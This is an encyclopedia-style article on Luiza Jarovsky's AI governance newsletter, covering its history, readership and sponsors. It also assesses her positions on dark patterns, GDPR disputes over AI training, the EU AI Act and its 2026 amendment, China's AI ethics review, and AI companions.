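# Luiza Jarovsky's AI governance newsletter and training program

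## The newsletter's history, format and readers

Luiza Jarovsky is a lawyer and privacy researcher who writes *Luiza's Newsletter*, which covers the law, policy and ethics of artificial intelligence. She also co-founded the AI, Tech & Privacy Academy (the Academy), a company that sells live courses on AI governance. The newsletter started in 2022 as *The Privacy Whisperer* and covered personal data. AI became its main subject over the next two years. In April 2026, Jarovsky said it had over 93,000 subscribers.

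Jarovsky studied law at the University of São Paulo from 2006 to 2010 and then practised in the city for about six years, mainly for startups, according to *Luiza Jarovsky*, a Tel Aviv University profile from her doctoral years. In 2015 she began an LL.M., a master's degree in law, at Tel Aviv University. The next year she received a Marie Curie fellowship to join Privacy&Us, an EU-funded network that trained doctoral researchers in privacy and usability. She researched fairness in data protection and dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as giving up more data. She proposed a definition and a taxonomy of dark patterns in *Dark Patterns in Personal Data Collection*. In 2021 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the profession's main membership body, gave her its Westin Scholar Award, according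 to a short biography from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation. She finished her doctorate in 2024, according to the dates in her LinkedIn profile.

### AI governance, the GDPR and the EU AI Act

AI governance means the laws, standards and internal procedures by which organisations and states direct and check the use of AI. Inside a company, much of it is routine work, such as listing the AI systems in use, assessing how each could affect people, testing it before launch and deciding when a human must step in. In *Meta's AI practices*, the newsletter's edition 108 of June 2024, Jarovsky recommended a model framework from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner that covers similar tasks, from assessing risk before a purchase to deciding what staff and customers should learn about the system. AI compliance is the narrower job of making sure an organisation's AI meets its legal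 duties, and is done mostly by lawyers, privacy officers and risk staff.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data and has applied since 2018. To collect or use information about identifiable people, an organisation needs one of a short list of legal bases, such as their consent or its own legitimate interests. Article 5 adds general principles, including fairness, transparency and collecting no more data than the purpose requires. In *Principle-Based AI Governance*, a December 2024 edition of the newsletter, Jarovsky explained that because these principles are in an article of the law and not in its preamble, authorities can enforce them directly and fine companies that break them.

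The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. It bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. For limited-risk systems it mostly requires disclosure, such as telling chatbot users that they are talking to a machine. General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed and changed some of the Act's duties, which disrupted the schedules of people preparing for them. Bartoletti (2026) argued in *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance* that companies should use the extra time to build governance that lasts beyond the deadlines.

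### From *The Privacy Whisperer* to *Luiza's Newsletter*

Jarovsky began working on the newsletter in April 2022, according to a copy of her LinkedIn profile on the recruitment site Stackforce (*Luiza Jarovsky, PhD*). The numbering roughly fits this date, since a weekly newsletter that reached its 96th edition in early May 2024 must have begun in the spring or summer of 2022.

The newsletter was previously called *The Privacy Whisperer*. An author biography that Piwik PRO, a web analytics company, published beside a January 2023 post described it as the largest independent newsletter on data protection and Jarovsky as the founder of Implement Privacy, an online privacy training platform. By spring 2024 the newsletter had its present name, *Luiza's Newsletter*. On the Apple page for *Luiza's Podcast*, as it stood between the March and May 2024 episodes, Jarovsky described herself as the newsletter's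 author and still as chief executive of Implement Privacy. Her June edition instead advertised courses from the AI, Tech & Privacy Academy. Her LinkedIn profile dates her time at the Academy from October 2022, so the training company seems to have changed its name rather than started afresh.

The subject had begun to shift from privacy to AI before either name changed. In the newsletter's description, which Newsletterly's *Luiza Jarovsky, PhD* copied in April 2026, Jarovsky writes that she has been obsessed with the proper governance of AI for three years. That places the shift in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Her podcast episodes from those months fit that date. One of the earliest, still visible on the podcast directory Chartable, is about parents who post pictures and videos of their children. The first interview, in March 2023, was about privacy in interface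 design. "AI" first appeared in the episode titles in April, at the end of a list that began with data mapping, the work of recording what personal data a company holds and where. From May to July, most titles combined the two subjects, as in "Privacy by Design in the Age of AI". In 2024, two episodes, one on AI governance and one on the EU AI Act, did not have "privacy" in their titles.

The written editions made the same shift a little later. Edition 108, in June 2024, still covered both fields. It led with Meta's use of posts and photos to train AI, and further down reported a complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb about dark patterns in Google's Chrome browser. By April 2025 the masthead included the phrase "AI's Legal and Ethical Challenges", and one edition was about what it would mean for art if films made with AI could win Oscars. A year later the subjects were broader still.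 Reletter's *Luiza's Newsletter*, a directory entry from April 2026, lists editions on AI companions, on three social divides that Jarovsky attributes to generative AI, and on China's approach to AI ethics. Edition 336, of 18 October 2026, led with an MIT paper about what AI agents do when left to explore on their own, as Newsroom America reported in *Luiza Jarovsky Highlights MIT Paper on "Agentic Play" Among AI Agents* (2026).

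The newsletter still covers privacy law, though now usually in connection with AI. Edition 286, also from April 2026, discussed Japan's decision to amend its privacy law to help AI developers. It warned that undoing digital rights could lead to a wider erosion of fundamental rights, a concern familiar to readers of *The Privacy Whisperer*.

### The podcast and the conversations

The podcast ran to 15 episodes, about 15 hours in all, between 21 March 2023 and 26 May 2024, according to Play Podcasts' *Luiza's Podcast*. Eleven came out in 2023. The first two guests ran privacy software companies. Later guests were mainly scholars and campaigners. They included Ann Cavoukian, who devised privacy by design (building data protection into a product from the start), and the American law professors Daniel Solove, Ryan Calo and Woodrow Hartzog. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, talked for 78 minutes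 about GDPR enforcement and a €1.2 billion fine against Meta.

The guests held different views of AI. In September 2023 she published a talk with Orly Lobel, a law professor, which covered Lobel's article "The Law of AI for Good" among other subjects. Two weeks later she published one with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna on the hype around AI and the arguments against it. Bender co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, a well-known critique of large language models. The guests on the last episode were Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who had covered the negotiations over the EU AI Act, Gianclaudio Malgieri, a law professor, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

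Several of these episodes were recordings of live sessions, which continued after the podcast ended. In *Privacy Challenges in the Age of AI, with Daniel Solove*, Jarovsky announced her second public conversation with Solove in the spring of 2025, about his book *On Privacy and Technology*, and advertised her next course at the end of the notice. The talk also became edition 195 of the newsletter. In 2026 she published conversations as separate editions. In late March she spoke with Raffaele Ciriello and Jessica Szczuka about their new papers on AI companions. In May, Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory University's law school explained her proposal for a US federal commission to regulate AI, according to the *Tag* page on Jarovsky at Newsroom America. As on the podcast, Jarovsky picks a specialist with a new book or paper and lets them explain it to practitioners.

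### Editions, prices and sponsors

Edition 108 is a good example of the free newsletter in 2024. It opened with a greeting that gave the current subscriber count, followed by a discount code for courses, a sponsor's message and the lead item, on Meta. The rest was a digest in which Jarovsky excerpted two academic papers, a report from the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) on AI in government, the noyb complaint and the Hong Kong framework. For most of these she provided several long quotations and a line or two of her own, and she called four of the five a "must-read". Ten job advertisements followed, from employers including Google, Walt Disney and a British water company. This was a serviceable way for a privacy officer with half an hour a week to keep up, but it contained little argument.

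Jarovsky's arguments were mostly for paying readers. In May 2024 they received a series on the AI Act called "EU AI Act Lab", and by June they also received a monthly recorded course. By December the paid series had become the "AI Governance Professional Edition", and subscribers received two newsletters a week, one free and one paid. Edition 155, *Principle-Based AI Governance*, was a paid edition about an AI bill that the Brazilian Senate had just approved. Jarovsky objected that some provisions were close to translations of the EU AI Act, without the body of EU law that supports the original, and that the bill's list of definitions was too short. She praised the bill because, unlike the EU Act, it had an explicit list of principles comparable to Article 5 of the GDPR. She suggested that people drafting a company's internal AI policy could likewise start from the company's core values.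 For non-paying readers, the text ended partway through her point about liability, with an invitation to subscribe.

Since then the free newsletter has moved away from the digest. "Against AI Idolatry", from February 2026, is an essay of just under a thousand words, and in her profile Jarovsky now mentions subscribers who never miss her "essays". The division between free and paid editions has also changed. Reletter marked all four of the latest editions in April 2026 as paid, including the conversation about AI companions, though its label does not distinguish fully closed editions from those with a free opening.

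Sidestack's directory entry, *Luiza's Newsletter*, lists a subscription at $12 a month or $115 a year. Its readership figure of 41,000 dates the entry to late 2024, and Jarovsky may have changed the price since. In December 2024 she wrote of "hundreds" of paying subscribers, who at the annual rate would bring in tens of thousands of dollars a year, or a little over a hundred thousand at most, before the platform's cut.

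The newsletter also has sponsors. Usercentrics, which sells software for managing website visitors' consent, paid for a place in edition 108 and used it for an article on cookies and marketing. HoundDog.ai, which makes privacy software for developers, has also been a sponsor. MineOS, a data-mapping company, sponsored the podcast episode on dark patterns in February 2024, and its chief executive, Gal Ringel, had been a guest in April 2023 and January 2024. None of the three is among the large AI developers that Jarovsky criticises, but all of them sell to companies that need to comply with privacy law, and those companies employ many of her readers.

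Jarovsky also spent much of 2024 trying to move her LinkedIn readers to her own site, which runs on the newsletter platform Substack. She had been publishing a version of the newsletter on LinkedIn, and in June she asked its readers to subscribe again on her site, where she said she had "more autonomy" and could build a closer relationship with them. In December she asked again, as a "personal request", and promised that those who moved would get each edition as soon as it came out. The move made commercial sense, because a writer on Substack holds her readers' email addresses, can charge them, and can still reach them if LinkedIn changes its feed.

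### What the subscriber counts show

Jarovsky often publishes her subscriber count, so its growth is fairly easy to follow. Reletter's *Weekly analyses and resources on AI Policy & Regulation*, an older directory entry, still shows the figure for edition 96.

| Edition | Date | Subscribers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | early May 2024 | 20,550+ (by email) | 120+ |
| 108 | June 2024 | 26,500+ | 135+ |
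| 155 | December 2024 | 42,400+ | 160+ |
| 197 | April 2025 | 59,200+ | |
| 285 | April 2026 | 93,100 | |

The newsletter gained roughly 3,000 subscribers a month over these two years, and somewhat more in early 2025. Growth may have slowed since. The latest figure is from about May 2026, when Jarovsky's LinkedIn profile still listed "over 93,000".

All of these figures come from Jarovsky. They count sign-ups, which are free, so the list must include people who stopped opening the emails long ago. Only the May 2024 figure is specifically for email subscribers. It is unclear whether the later figures include LinkedIn followers, or count people twice if they followed her from LinkedIn to Substack. Open rates would resolve much of this uncertainty, but she does not publish them alongside the totals. If "hundreds" of paying readers meant fewer than a thousand, they made up less than 2.4 per cent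 of the list in December 2024.

Public reactions are even sparser. "Against AI Idolatry" had 72 likes, 19 comments and 18 reposts after five days, according to SheWritesAI (2026), a digest of women's writing on AI. With around 90,000 subscribers, that is about one like for every 1,250. The four editions that Reletter listed in April 2026 had between 16 and 60 likes each. These counts understate readership, because most people who read a newsletter in their inbox never react to it publicly. The same digest listed an essay from the Center for Humane Technology, a well-known American non-profit, with 96 likes, which suggests that such numbers are ordinary for the genre.

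The readers appear to be professionals with an interest in AI governance. The best evidence is that Jarovsky offers them job listings in the field, advice on drafting company policies and discounts on professional training. The few comments under the LinkedIn versions also suggest this. A chief information security officer praised edition 108, and a software-licensing lawyer in Brazil and a specialist in AI and public policy replied to the Brazilian edition.

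## Dark patterns, privacy and the generative AI companies

Jarovsky's paper *Dark Patterns in Personal Data Collection* has a 2022 version and a later revision that discusses EU rules in force since February 2024. Both define a dark pattern in privacy as an interface design choice that manipulates a person's decision in a way that harms their privacy and benefits the service provider. Jarovsky classifies designs that steer people towards sharing less data as nudges rather than dark patterns, though she dislikes them too because they also exploit predictable errors of judgement.

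### The taxonomy

Jarovsky collected examples from websites where the public posts bad designs, and from reports by the Norwegian Consumer Council, the French data protection authority and academics. She sorted them using four grounds from the Principles of European Contract Law, which she adapted to interfaces. Under this model code, a party can get out of a contract if the decision to sign it was flawed in certain ways.

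| Category | Ground in contract law | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Threat | Pushes people to share more than they intended in order to keep using a service | A photo app refuses to run without access to location and contacts |
| Hinder | Excessive benefit or unfair advantage | Delays, hides or complicates protective choices | A cookie banner offers "accept all" or "more information", and the second option leads to dozens of switches with no "reject all" |
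| Mislead | Mistake | Confuses people with wording, symbols or layout | A padlock appears beside an option that exposes data |
| Misrepresent | Fraud | Gives people false information | A site says that it needs data which it could do without |

This scheme is useful because it is based on what happened to the person's decision, which a lawyer must also examine when consent is in dispute. The analogies are loose, though, and Jarovsky concedes that "pressure" is milder than a threat in contract law. Her examples show that such designs exist, but not how common they are or how many people they sway.

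Jarovsky does not require proof of bad motives to call a design a dark pattern. In the 2022 version of her definition, she wrote that a dark pattern must be "malicious", but she counted any design that leaves people worse off as malicious, whatever the designer intended. In the revised version, she dropped the word and used the design's objective goal instead.

### When a dark pattern breaks the GDPR

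Consent is one of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing personal data. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Jarovsky argues that consent obtained through a dark pattern is not freely given, because the design exploits biases the person is unaware of. Some designs also require consent for a service that does not need the data. She expects less from the requirement that consent be informed, because a company can disclose its identity and purposes in a text that hardly anyone reads and still manipulate people.

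Many dark patterns do not involve consent. Someone who gives up on confusing privacy settings has not agreed to anything. For these cases Jarovsky relies on the fairness principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, which does not define fairness. She uses the UK regulator's interpretation, that organisations should handle data as people would reasonably expect and not deceive them when collecting it. She thinks Article 25, on data protection by design, is too general for designers to know what to avoid. She wants the law to be based on "Homo manipulable", a person with biases that companies can exploit, rather than the rational chooser of economics.

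Her claim that the GDPR leaves the collection of data almost unregulated is weaker. The GDPR's definition of processing includes collection, as she acknowledges in the revised version, so the fairness principle already applies when a user first encounters the interface. The problem she identifies is mostly a lack of guidance and enforcement.

Regulators have since supplied some of the guidance. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued guidelines on dark patterns. The GDPR directly prohibits some of the practices in the guidelines, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. In California, agreement obtained through dark patterns does not count as consent. In Principle's *"Dark patterns" targeted by EU institutions* explains that the EU's Digital Services Act bans dark patterns on online platforms. Jarovsky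 points out that the ban excludes practices the GDPR covers. She reports that the European Commission and the OECD both cited her taxonomy with approval in 2022.

Scholars disagree about how to define dark patterns. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviewed the research and found no consistent definition, only a set of related concerns. Jarovsky avoids part of this problem by dealing only with privacy. *'Dark patterns'*, a chapter comparing EU consumer and data protection law, takes a more positive view of Article 25 than she does. It concludes that data protection by design could be useful, though, like Jarovsky, it criticizes a lack of clarity.

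### Meta and the posts of European users

In June 2024 Meta was preparing to train its AI on the public posts and photos of Europeans. In edition 108 of the newsletter, Jarovsky wrote that, according to Meta's privacy policy, the company trained on users' posts and pictures, the training data included personal information, and people without an account were affected if someone else posted a photo of them. She added that it was unclear how well the opt-out forms worked.

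Jarovsky relied on noyb for the legal objection to Meta's plan, which noyb had asked 11 European authorities to stop. She quoted noyb, which called the objection form "a farce" because Meta required users to log in and give personal reasons, and left some 400 million people to object instead of asking for their consent. In its Irish complaint, noyb also argued that Meta had no legitimate interest that overrode those of its users, and that "artificial intelligence technology" was a technical means, not a purpose.

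The form is a good example of the "hinder" category, and one reader commented that it looked like "friction by design". Jarovsky did not connect the form to her own research and added little legal analysis to the passages she quoted. She might have mentioned that Article 21 of the GDPR ties this right to object to a person's "particular situation", which gave Meta some basis for asking for reasons.

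Fratta (2024), Meta's privacy policy director for global engagement, defended the company in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*. He wrote that Meta would use only content that adults had made public, and no private messages with friends and family. He argued that without this public content, the models would not understand European languages and culture properly. Meta relied on legitimate interests, as he said other AI companies did, and had sent over two billion notifications with a link to the objection form, which took three clicks to reach. He said Meta would honour every European objection. If so, the reason someone gave made no difference to the result, though having to write one could still put people off.

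On 14 June, Meta said it was delaying the training at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead EU regulator. Jarovsky wrote that "noyb's actions worked". The complaints probably helped, but the Irish regulator credited its own "intensive engagement" with Meta, and a German consumer association had also sent the company a warning letter.

Jarovsky also wrote that outside Europe everything posted on Meta's products remained "fair game". The policy she had quoted excluded private messages, but she was right that Europeans had more protection. When asked at an Australian hearing that September why it had not offered Australians an opt-out, Meta said it offered one in the EU because of regulation there, according to Fortune (2024).

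### The restart and the Cologne ruling

The EDPB adopted an opinion on AI models in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The board accepted that legitimate interests could be a legal basis for training AI on personal data. In April 2025, Meta announced that training would start on 27 May under a revised plan. This time users could object without giving a reason, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) noted. The objection covered only what they had posted themselves, and Meta had a separate form for content that others had shared about them.

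The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. On 23 May 2025 the court refused, after working through the test for legitimate interests:

1. **Is the interest legitimate?** Commercial interests can qualify, and Meta had described concretely what it wanted to build.
2. **Is the processing necessary?** The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative that would intrude less and still let Meta adapt its AI to regional habits.
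3. **Do the interests of the people affected outweigh it?** The court found that they did not, largely because users could object or make their posts private. It considered the objection form uncomplicated and about six weeks' notice sufficient.

The court agreed with the critics on several points. It held that users could not have expected Meta to train AI on anything they posted before 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. It also recognised Jarovsky's point that people who appear in someone else's posts cannot prevent the use of their data if the account holder does nothing, but it judged the intrusion to be fairly minor.

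The court's reasoning on sensitive data, such as health information, is less secure. The GDPR generally prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, and the court was certain that Meta's training data would contain some. But it held that, for data about third parties, the prohibition took effect only once the person concerned asked for removal. It argued that the EU could hardly lead in AI if the law made training on mass data impossible. The court left open whether the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the matter in full proceedings.

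The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the dismissal of the case convincing, but Hamburg's data protection commissioner had opened urgent proceedings shortly before the training began, to keep German users' data out of it for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). A later Taylor Wessing (2025) article confirmed that training went ahead on 27 May. The law firm Loschelder (2025) wrote that the Cologne judgment is final, but that the court had made only the summary assessment usual in urgent cases. For now, the judgment counts against noyb's position that Meta needed consent. It has little bearing on the form Jarovsky criticised in 2024, because Meta had changed the form by then.

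### The Ghibli portraits

In the last week of March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT, and people began turning their photos into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. On 29 March, Jarovsky posted a thread on X about the trend, which she considered a "PR trick" to get images for training AI (Business Today, *PR trick to gain access to thousands of images to train AI*, 2025).

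Jarovsky argued that OpenAI has more freedom when people upload their own photos, because they consent under Article 6(1)(a) of the GDPR. If it scrapes pictures from the internet, it normally has to rely on legitimate interests and weigh its own interests against those of the people shown, as in the Meta case. CryptoRank's *The dangers of 'Ghiblifying' your selfie with ChatGPT* quoted her as saying that OpenAI was gaining "free and easy access to many thousands of new faces". According to The Tatva, an Indian news site, she also said that only OpenAI kept the originals, while social networks and other AI companies saw just the Ghibli versions.

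The claim about consent is wrong, or at least far too hasty. Someone who uploads a photo to get a portrait has asked only for that, and the GDPR would require specific and unambiguous agreement to the photo's use for training, the standard Jarovsky set out in her own paper. Many of the photos also showed partners, friends or children, and the uploader cannot simply consent on behalf of other adults.

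OpenAI's opt-out also fits legitimate interests much better than consent. Its privacy policy allowed it to train on uploaded images unless the user opted out, as the Spanish law firm Letslaw explained and Jarovsky herself mentioned. Under the GDPR, consent requires an affirmative action, so failing to opt out is not consent. Relying on legitimate interests would bring back the balancing test that Jarovsky thought OpenAI had avoided. Consent would not be especially convenient for OpenAI either, because people can withdraw it and, as the Cologne court noted, data is hard to delete from a trained model.

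Her intuition that uploads are different has some merit, however. When judging what people can reasonably expect, the EDPB considers whether they gave their data directly to the company, so OpenAI might pass the balancing test more easily with uploaded photos than with scraped ones. But the board also considers whether the data was already public, and a family photo from someone's phone usually was not.

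Her point about the originals mostly holds for such private photos, which no scraper could have found, but not for everything people uploaded. Fortune (2025) described Ghibli versions of a famous Olympic photo and the "Disaster Girl" meme, both already widely available online. Cloud storage providers and messaging services often hold copies of private photos too. Access to an image also does not show that OpenAI trained on it.

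The evidence for a "trick" is weak. Fortune reported that OpenAI "largely encouraged" the trend, and PR Daily's *The Scoop* reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave himself a Ghibli-style profile picture. A company that only wanted to promote a popular new product would have done the same, so neither fact shows that OpenAI launched or promoted the feature to collect faces.

Some news sites made the legal claim stronger or vaguer when they repeated it. LatestLY told readers that uploading a photo meant giving "explicit consent", a term the GDPR reserves for stricter cases such as sensitive data. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's Ghibli-style tool raises privacy and data issues* attributed the argument to "experts", which made one lawyer's thread sound like a shared professional view.

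Jarovsky could have drawn a better argument from her dark-pattern paper. The paper lists privacy-invasive defaults under "hinder", and training on people's photos unless they find the opt-out could well qualify. It also describes the bandwagon effect, in which people share photos freely because everyone around them does. Her definition does not depend on motive, so she would have needed to show what users saw when they uploaded a photo and how easily they could find the opt-out, rather than that OpenAI planned anything.

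## Her positions on the EU AI Act, regulation and AI risk

Jarovsky wants elected governments to regulate AI soon, through binding law. In 2024 she presented the EU AI Act as a big step forward, though she found parts of it badly written. People who think Europe's rules cost too much would dispute her priorities, as would people who think governments should deal with catastrophic risks first.

### From the negotiations to the AI Omnibus

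EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 21 May 2024. By early May, Jarovsky had already sent paying subscribers several editions of her "EU AI Act Lab", according to Reletter's older entry.

On 26 May she published her podcast episode about the Act with Luca Bertuzzi, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Risto Uuk. In her notes to the episode, *AI Act*, she listed topics for discussion, which were transparency, explainability, the fundamental rights impact assessment and the difficult moments in the last months of the negotiations. The assessment requires public bodies and some companies, such as banks that assess credit, to work out, before using a high-risk system, how it could affect people's rights. Jarovsky called the Act a "game changer" but also promised a discussion of its most problematic issues, meaning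 those that might affect how the EU protects fundamental rights. None of the topics she listed was about the Act's cost to companies.

Jarovsky was more critical that December, in her edition on Brazil's AI bill. She described the EU Act's wording as "sometimes confusing, incomplete, or flawed", and warned that long, complicated provisions are harder to understand and easier for malicious parties to abuse. She also asked where anyone was supposed to find the principles behind "human-centric and trustworthy AI", which Article 1 gives as the Act's purpose. Article 14 requires human oversight, but that duty is too specific to guide the interpretation of the whole law.

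This is a fair criticism, but a list of principles would also have problems. The GDPR's list, for instance, does not define fairness. A company preparing for an inspection may well prefer a long, ugly provision with specific requirements.

The Act's first bans began to apply in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models followed in August. In December 2025, Jarovsky forecast more legal action against AI in the coming year and thought the EU and American states might push for stricter rules. The EU mostly loosened its rules instead. The European Commission had proposed the AI Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, in November 2025, and Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The institutions reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, and the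 amendment entered into force on 27 July.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
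| Ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The law firm DLA Piper said in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the deal neither suspended the Act nor amounted to wholesale deregulation. Rights groups were more critical. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law welcomed the negotiators' rejection of some of the most dangerous changes, but said in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the deal still rolled back fundamental rights protections. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objected that it also weakened public transparency.

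Jarovsky's own argument was more general. In March 2026, while the EU was still working on the amendment, she wrote that AI was advancing and spreading so fast that elected authorities had to make bold decisions immediately or risk irreversible harm. This is an argument against postponing rules, but it doesn't imply that she shares the rights groups' objections to particular clauses.

### China's ethics review

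In early April 2026, China's industry ministry and several other agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI. In edition 285, Jarovsky praised them for tying ethical principles to legal duties. She also attacked "AI ethics washing", in which organisations advertise ethical principles without being bound by them. According to the edition's subtitle, as reproduced by Reletter, China's approach is "more comprehensive, structured, and pragmatic" than what exists in the United States and the EU.

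The measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation, which sets out this procedure:

1. The person in charge of a project applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, or to an outside review centre if it has no suitable committee. The application covers the algorithm, the sources of data, the expected users, the ethical risks and a plan for emergencies.
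2. At least five committee members meet to consider the project's benefit to people, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse.
3. If the project is on a government list, an expert group organised by the authorities reviews the committee's opinion. The committee then makes its final decision on the basis of the experts' findings.
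4. After approval, the committee generally reviews the project at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the list. It can suspend or end the project.

This understandably appealed to Jarovsky. Article 3 of the measures lists general principles, which she had found lacking in the EU Act, and Article 15 turns them into questions that a committee must consider. A company can publish a voluntary code for almost nothing and drop it when it becomes inconvenient, whereas a legal procedure requires one party to apply and another to decide, and an official can later ask both to explain their reasons.

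Her comparison is too generous to China, though. She praised the measures when they were only days old, and their text cannot show how often committees refuse projects or what happens to companies that ignore the procedure. Jarovsky would hardly accept a company's description of its own ethics process as proof that it works, and a government's rules should be treated with the same caution. The first review also takes place inside the organisation that wants to carry out the project. The measures tell organisations to ensure that their committees can work independently, but a committee that depends on the organisation for staff, offices and money may find it difficult to refuse a project.

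State power is a more serious problem. The government decides which projects need expert review, and Geopolitechs notes that these include projects affecting public opinion. The measures also count risks to "public order" as ethical risks. In a country that censors political speech, officials could use the same review to block both a system that manipulates people and one that helps them criticise the government.

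The EU's written rules are also not as far behind as the subtitle suggests. The EU Act turns principles into duties too, including human oversight, record-keeping and checks on training data. However, most of these duties belong to the high-risk rules, which the AI Omnibus has now postponed, so the EU compares somewhat less favorably than it did in April.

### Japan's privacy law

Edition 286, "The AI Wave Reaches Privacy Law", came out a few days later. Jarovsky's warning that "undoing digital rights" could erode fundamental rights more widely is strongest as an argument about precedent. Once a government weakens a right because an industry needs data, it has accepted that industrial policy can override rights, and the next industry will ask for the same treatment.

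The Japanese law does permit broader use of personal data for certain statistical purposes, including AI development, and it passed after "unusually contentious" parliamentary debate, according to the regulatory news service MLex. The European Commission's wider Digital Omnibus would also loosen data rules by amending the GDPR. It is separate from the AI Omnibus and was still going through the legislative process when the AI Omnibus was finished.

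But Japan also tightened its law. The lawyer Takashi Nakazaki explained in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* that the bill loosened some rules but set stricter limits on children's data, data about facial features and some kinds of data sharing. PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) adds that the amendment, promulgated on 17 July, introduces administrative fines. "Undoing digital rights" therefore describes only half of the amendment, which gives people in Japan less control over some uses of their data for AI but gives the regulator more power to punish companies that break the remaining rules. Jarovsky's warning about a wider erosion of rights is a prediction that Japan's amendment alone cannot confirm.

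### The Commission's case for delay

The Commission defends its changes as a way to reduce administrative burdens, make compliance easier and help the EU compete in technology, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Supporters of the changes can argue from cost, timing and competitiveness, and the timing argument has the best evidence.

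The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission was still consulting until 23 June on draft guidelines for deciding which systems count as high-risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. Companies could hardly be expected to finish preparing before they knew for certain whether the duties applied to them. Parliament likewise justified the delay by the need to prepare guidance and technical standards.

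AlgorithmWatch accepts that these tools matter but argues that the Commission should have supported the law with guidance, resources and timely work on standards instead of reopening it. This is a good criticism of how the Commission spent 2025, but it was less helpful by the summer of 2026, when the standards were late, whoever was to blame. The late standards would have made a short extension easy to defend. On their own, they are a weaker justification for the 16 months that the EU chose for most high-risk uses.

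The evidence on cost is weaker. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the Commission's package is supposed to save €5 billion by 2029. That is about €11 for each person in the EU, and it covers changes to privacy, cookie and data rules as well as the AI Act. A small company that sells recruitment software would bear far more of the burden than most. Still, the figure does not show that the AI Act was holding back the European economy.

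Even some critics of the Act think the Omnibus did little for competitiveness. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, but in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels has mainly bought itself time. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry groups complained deregulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far.

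The Commission was also under outside pressure. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, published by the Polish Institute of International Affairs, describes American tariff threats and lobbying by technology companies. It cites a campaign group's estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over a third more than two years earlier. This lobbying supports Jarovsky's view that elected authorities need to act independently of the companies they regulate, though it does not make the industry's arguments wrong.

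Jarovsky and Raposo both criticize the Act, Jarovsky for its drafting and Raposo for how much it requires. Nobody can yet judge from experience whether those requirements are worthwhile, because the high-risk duties have never applied. Their postponement means that nobody can measure what the duties prevent, or how many products they discourage, until at least 2028.

### Chatbots and AI companions

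Jarovsky has been especially worried about chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or confidants. In the subtitle of her spring 2025 edition "The Hidden Dangers of AI Chatbots", she said that lawmakers had "vastly underestimated" the risk. In another edition, "We Must Fix AI Chatbots' Design", she wrote that "we got it wrong with social media" and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Edition 283, published in March 2026, was the conversation with Ciriello and Szczuka about AI companions.

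This concern follows from her research on dark patterns. A companion app that seems hurt when its user wants to leave can exploit loneliness much as a bad cookie banner exploits impatience. The AI Act covers part of the problem by banning manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI. But a user can know that a companion is software and still become dependent on it, so disclosure alone will not do much.

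The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, takes a different view of what to do. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that chatbots differ greatly from social media and that the same regulatory methods will not work for them. It criticises proposals that rely on age verification, vague definitions of harm and the idea of online addiction, partly because they inconvenience adults. These objections are reasonable. Age checks, for example, can require every adult to hand over more personal data, which a privacy lawyer has reason to dislike.

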